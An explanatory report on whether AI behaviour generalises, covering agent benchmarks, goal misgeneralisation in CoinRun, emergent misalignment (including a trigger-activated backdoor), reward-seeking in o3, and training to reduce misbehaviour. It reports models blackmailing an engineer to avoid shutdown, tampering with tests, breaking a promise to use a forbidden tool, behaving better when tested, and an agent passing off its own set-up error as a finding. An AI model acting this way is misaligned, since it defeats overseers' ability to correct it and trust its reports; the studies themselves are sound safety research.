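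In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low for them to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra treated these failures as an important finding about the models instead of a mistake in its own set-up. Noticing such a mistake cannot be checked in the same way as writing the experiment's code.

Hong repeated the exercise in November with six models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but no model met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it harder for them to correct themselves.

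Epoch is a single employer with specialised needs, and its graders presumably had preferences that are hard to write down. A broader test, the Remote Labor Index, gives similar results. It uses real freelance projects, from architecture to animation, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

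Arithmetic explains part of the gap between these results and ordinary benchmark scores. If a project has ten requirements and a model meets each with an independent probability of 0.9, it meets all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). At a probability of 0.99, it would meet all ten about 90% of the time. Success on whole projects can therefore stay low for a long time and then rise quickly.

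Another possible explanation is how the models are trained. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which a program can calculate for a proof or a piece of code but not easily for a research plan. Chollet and colleagues argued that AI could reliably automate a field if its training data covered the subject well enough and success could be checked automatically. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. There is good evidence that the gap is large. It is harder to establish whether the gap is growing, because METR counts hours while Epoch counts requirements, and scores on open-ended tasks are also rising.

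The leading models do better on unfamiliar tasks where a program can check success, such as the ARC-AGI-3 games, than on familiar tasks with no single correct answer, such as designing a chart. This is evidence against the view that unfamiliar tasks are the main limit on language models.

To find out whether models can learn unfamiliar tasks, testers could prepare several new kinds of task and keep even their format secret until a model's developer had finished training it. They would test the model once, alongside people with similar memory aids. Software would score some tasks, and judges would compare the results of others without knowing which came from a person. If finished models matched people on their first encounter, practice with the test could not explain it. If they failed at first and later models succeeded only after the format became public, practice would be a more likely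 explanation than a general ability to learn.

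## Does good or bad behaviour carry over from one task to another?

A general system's behaviour on untested tasks depends on what it learned from other tasks. If a lesson in honesty always carried over, developers could make a general system safe by teaching it well in a few settings. Researchers have seen good behaviour carry over to new tasks, but they have also seen faults spread in the same way, and systems apply their skills to a new task without their good behaviour.

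### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin without hitting monsters or other obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was at the far right of every training level, next to a wall.

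The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but pursued the wrong goal. This can be more harmful than losing the skills, which would only have left the agent stuck, because a skilled agent can do a great deal of damage while pursuing the wrong goal.

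The reward was correct, but getting the coin and going right earned the same points in training, and going right was probably easier to learn.

To learn more about the agent's goal, the team let it pass through the end wall. It kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to those values. The part that chose actions and the part that estimated reward had therefore learned different wrong goals.

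Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned the right goal by continuing to train, without rewards, on levels with moved coins. But these remedies are easiest to apply when a developer already suspects which cue the agent has mistaken for the goal. The original 100,000 levels varied in many ways, but the coin was always in the same position.

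Sometimes training does not determine which goal is right. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) compared more than 100 sequences of training tasks in over 250 unfamiliar environments and found that salient features drive what agents pursue in new settings.

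The CoinRun experiments show that a correct reward and a perfect training record are not enough to rule out a model pursuing the wrong goal. The CoinRun agents were small networks trained only on the game, whereas a language model has learned about coins from its training text, and a user can tell it to fetch one. The experiments therefore don't measure how often deployed models pursue the wrong goal.

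### Emergent misalignment

A fault can also spread to tasks unrelated to the one where the model learned it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with security flaws and does not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, meaning ones that went against human interests, about 20% of the time. It recommended harmful actions, for example, or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. Other models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, also showed the effect. Nature published a later version of the study in January 2026.

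The controls suggest that deception mattered more than the code. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. That model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know about it could have missed the problem.

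One proposed explanation is that a language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning changes which one it tends to play. Suppose a model starts out treating a helpful character as 99 times as likely as a malicious one, and that a malicious character is twice as likely to secretly supply flawed code. Each training example of secretly flawed code then doubles the odds of the malicious character. After ten examples, the odds are 99 to 1,024, or about 10 to 1 in favour of the malicious character. If the user in each example asks for flawed code, both characters are equally likely to write it, so the odds stay at 99 to 1 in favour of the helpful one. Real training adjusts weights instead of calculating odds, but this explanation would account for why the security class made such a difference.

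*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence for a shared change of this kind. The team compared the models' activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers, before and after fine-tuning. The changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on the unrelated test questions. The misalignment was broad but uneven. Activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well a model would later behave on particular questions, so some of the unevenness probably came from the original model. The team also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

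Betley and colleagues chose bad examples on purpose, and the 20% applies only to the questions they selected, so it isn't an estimate for the models that companies sell. But ordinary training can teach bad habits by accident. A model may learn reward hacking, which is earning reward by cheating, such as by tampering with the tests that check its code. Researchers have found that training on obvious reward hacking can also increase misaligned behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

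### Teaching good behaviour

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Anthropic's own Claude 4 models did this mainly because their safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary conversations, had not carried over to situations in which the model used tools to act. The model seemed to treat the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and to behave as an AI in such a story might. It misbehaved more often when the AI character had a name other than Claude.

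The team first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas very similar to those in the test, using only responses in which it behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. Responses that also discussed the model's values and ethics worked much better, and so did a different kind of data, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice:

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the test |
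|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, even though none of it required the model to act. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers, each of which Claude had rewritten to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

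Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not on separate automated audits. The advice data produced the best overall result on an older version of the audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have missed this other misbehaviour.

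Training on documents could also improve behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well, which cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Even adding tool descriptions to safety-training conversations that did not need them reduced misbehaviour, perhaps because it made the training more like the situations in which agents work.

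These results come from older Claude models and mostly from invented situations, so they do not show how often current agents misbehave at work. Jack Lindsey, also of Anthropic, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious method did not carry over, though they reported some methods that did.

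How far good behaviour spreads may also depend on the model. OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning in realistic scenarios, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness, improved models on a range of other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, replicated this with the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The training also made the model better at resisting prompts to play a harmful character. But the benefits were much weaker in the other models they tried. They suspected that their artificial training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

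### Models that follow the grader

In CoinRun, the agent learned to move right instead of to reach the coin. A language model might similarly learn to do what its grader rewards instead of what the developers want. The grader is the program or model that scores its answers during training, and the two goals lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader is right. Unlike the right-hand side of a CoinRun level, a grader is present in every task the model trains on by reinforcement learning.

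Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Asking a model about this is unreliable, because it may recognise the question as a test. The researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI instead changed its beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, in which the grader prefers one behaviour and the company's leaders prefer the opposite. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. They then measured

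gap = (rate of the behaviour when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the leaders prefer it)

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. If the documents had included only that preference, the model might have treated it as the users' preference too, and trying to help users would have looked like reward-seeking.

The team applied the method to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then discovers that it needs the tool to finish its task. These are the rates at which it broke its promise:

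| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version could therefore look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it expected the grader to reward. A similar trend appeared across 14 coding tests, where the documents were about harmless style choices such as single or double quotation marks. In these tests, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties.

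To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one users and one OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. The cheating version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, reports a far smaller effect in a similar experiment with Kimi K2.5. This matched Redwood's impression that Kimi K2.5 had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

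The main results concern versions of o3 that OpenAI never released, and most of the tests involved programming. The documents may also have changed more than the model's beliefs about the grader, since both sets made the early version break fewer promises, possibly by drawing its attention to honesty. Reinforcement learning also does not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a small replication for a training course, did not find it in the open model Olmo 3.

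If a released model did seek reward, good scores on safety tests would be weak evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is grading it. Further safety training might only teach it what graders reward in more situations. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, which makes it more important to know why a model behaves well.

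### Whether varied training helps

More variety fixed the problem in CoinRun, and Kutasov and colleagues also found that varied data improved behaviour. Yet Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, predicts that more varied reinforcement learning can favour reward-seeking when total computation stays the same. It gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, even if it starts out very rare.

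A simplified calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose training has 20 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that earns reward in it. A model can succeed in each environment either with a trick that works only there or by seeking reward, which works everywhere. Each trick starts with a weight of 100, and reward-seeking starts with 1.

- **One environment:** both strategies double 20 times, so the trick remains 100 times as strong.
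- **Two environments, 10 rounds each:** each trick doubles 10 times and reaches 102,400. Reward-seeking doubles 20 times and reaches 1,048,576, about 10 times as much.
- **Ten environments, 2 rounds each:** each trick reaches only 400, while reward-seeking again reaches 1,048,576, over 2,600 times as much.

This assumes that seeking reward in one environment makes a model more likely to seek it in the others. If the habit did not carry over, it would have no advantage over the tricks.

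The same calculation applies to any strategy that works everywhere, including doing what the developers want. If the grader is always right, doing what the developers want doubles 20 times, just as reward-seeking does, and whichever started stronger stays ahead. If the grader rewards the wrong behaviour in 3 of the 20 rounds, doing what the developers want doubles only 17 times, and reward-seeking gains on it by a factor of 2³ = 8.

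The kind of variety matters. Moving the coin helped because it separated the coin from the right-hand side of the level. Adding a thousand programming tasks with flawed graders would give the model more practice at following the graders, including when they are wrong, because it would not separate the graders' scores from what the developers want in the same way.

### Which spreads more easily

On an optimistic reading of this evidence, generality makes safety easier, because good behaviour taught in one task can carry over to all the others. The advice experiment best supports this reading, since a small amount of conversation changed how a model acted with tools. Narrow systems would not get this benefit, because developers would have to teach each one separately. On a pessimistic reading, faults can carry over just as widely. Flawed code from a narrow programming system would still be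 dangerous, but that system could not also give bad medical advice.

Neither reading is right about every case. Claude's early safety training carried over poorly from conversations to tool use, even though the model was general enough to do both. Training on insecure code affected answers to unrelated questions, but only some of them. The sizes of the two effects can't be compared fairly because the experiments used different models, data and tests.

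A widely used agent is safe only if good behaviour carries over to almost every task, whereas a fault that spreads to only a few important tasks can do serious harm. Suppose good training makes an agent behave well 99% of the time. Over a million tasks, it still misbehaves in 10,000. Testing may not reveal the problem, since such an agent has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent tests without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The imbalance between good and bad behaviour favours the pessimistic reading for agents that can take drastic actions, and matters less for a model whose answers people check.

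A better test would start with several copies of a current model that differ only in their safety training. Outside testers who had not seen the training data would write tasks ranging from very similar to that data to completely unlike it, including some in which the model had good reason to think that no grader was present. Good behaviour would have carried over if misbehaviour stayed as rare on unfamiliar tasks as on familiar ones, and was no more common when the grader seemed to be absent. The developer would also need to check records of real use, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.
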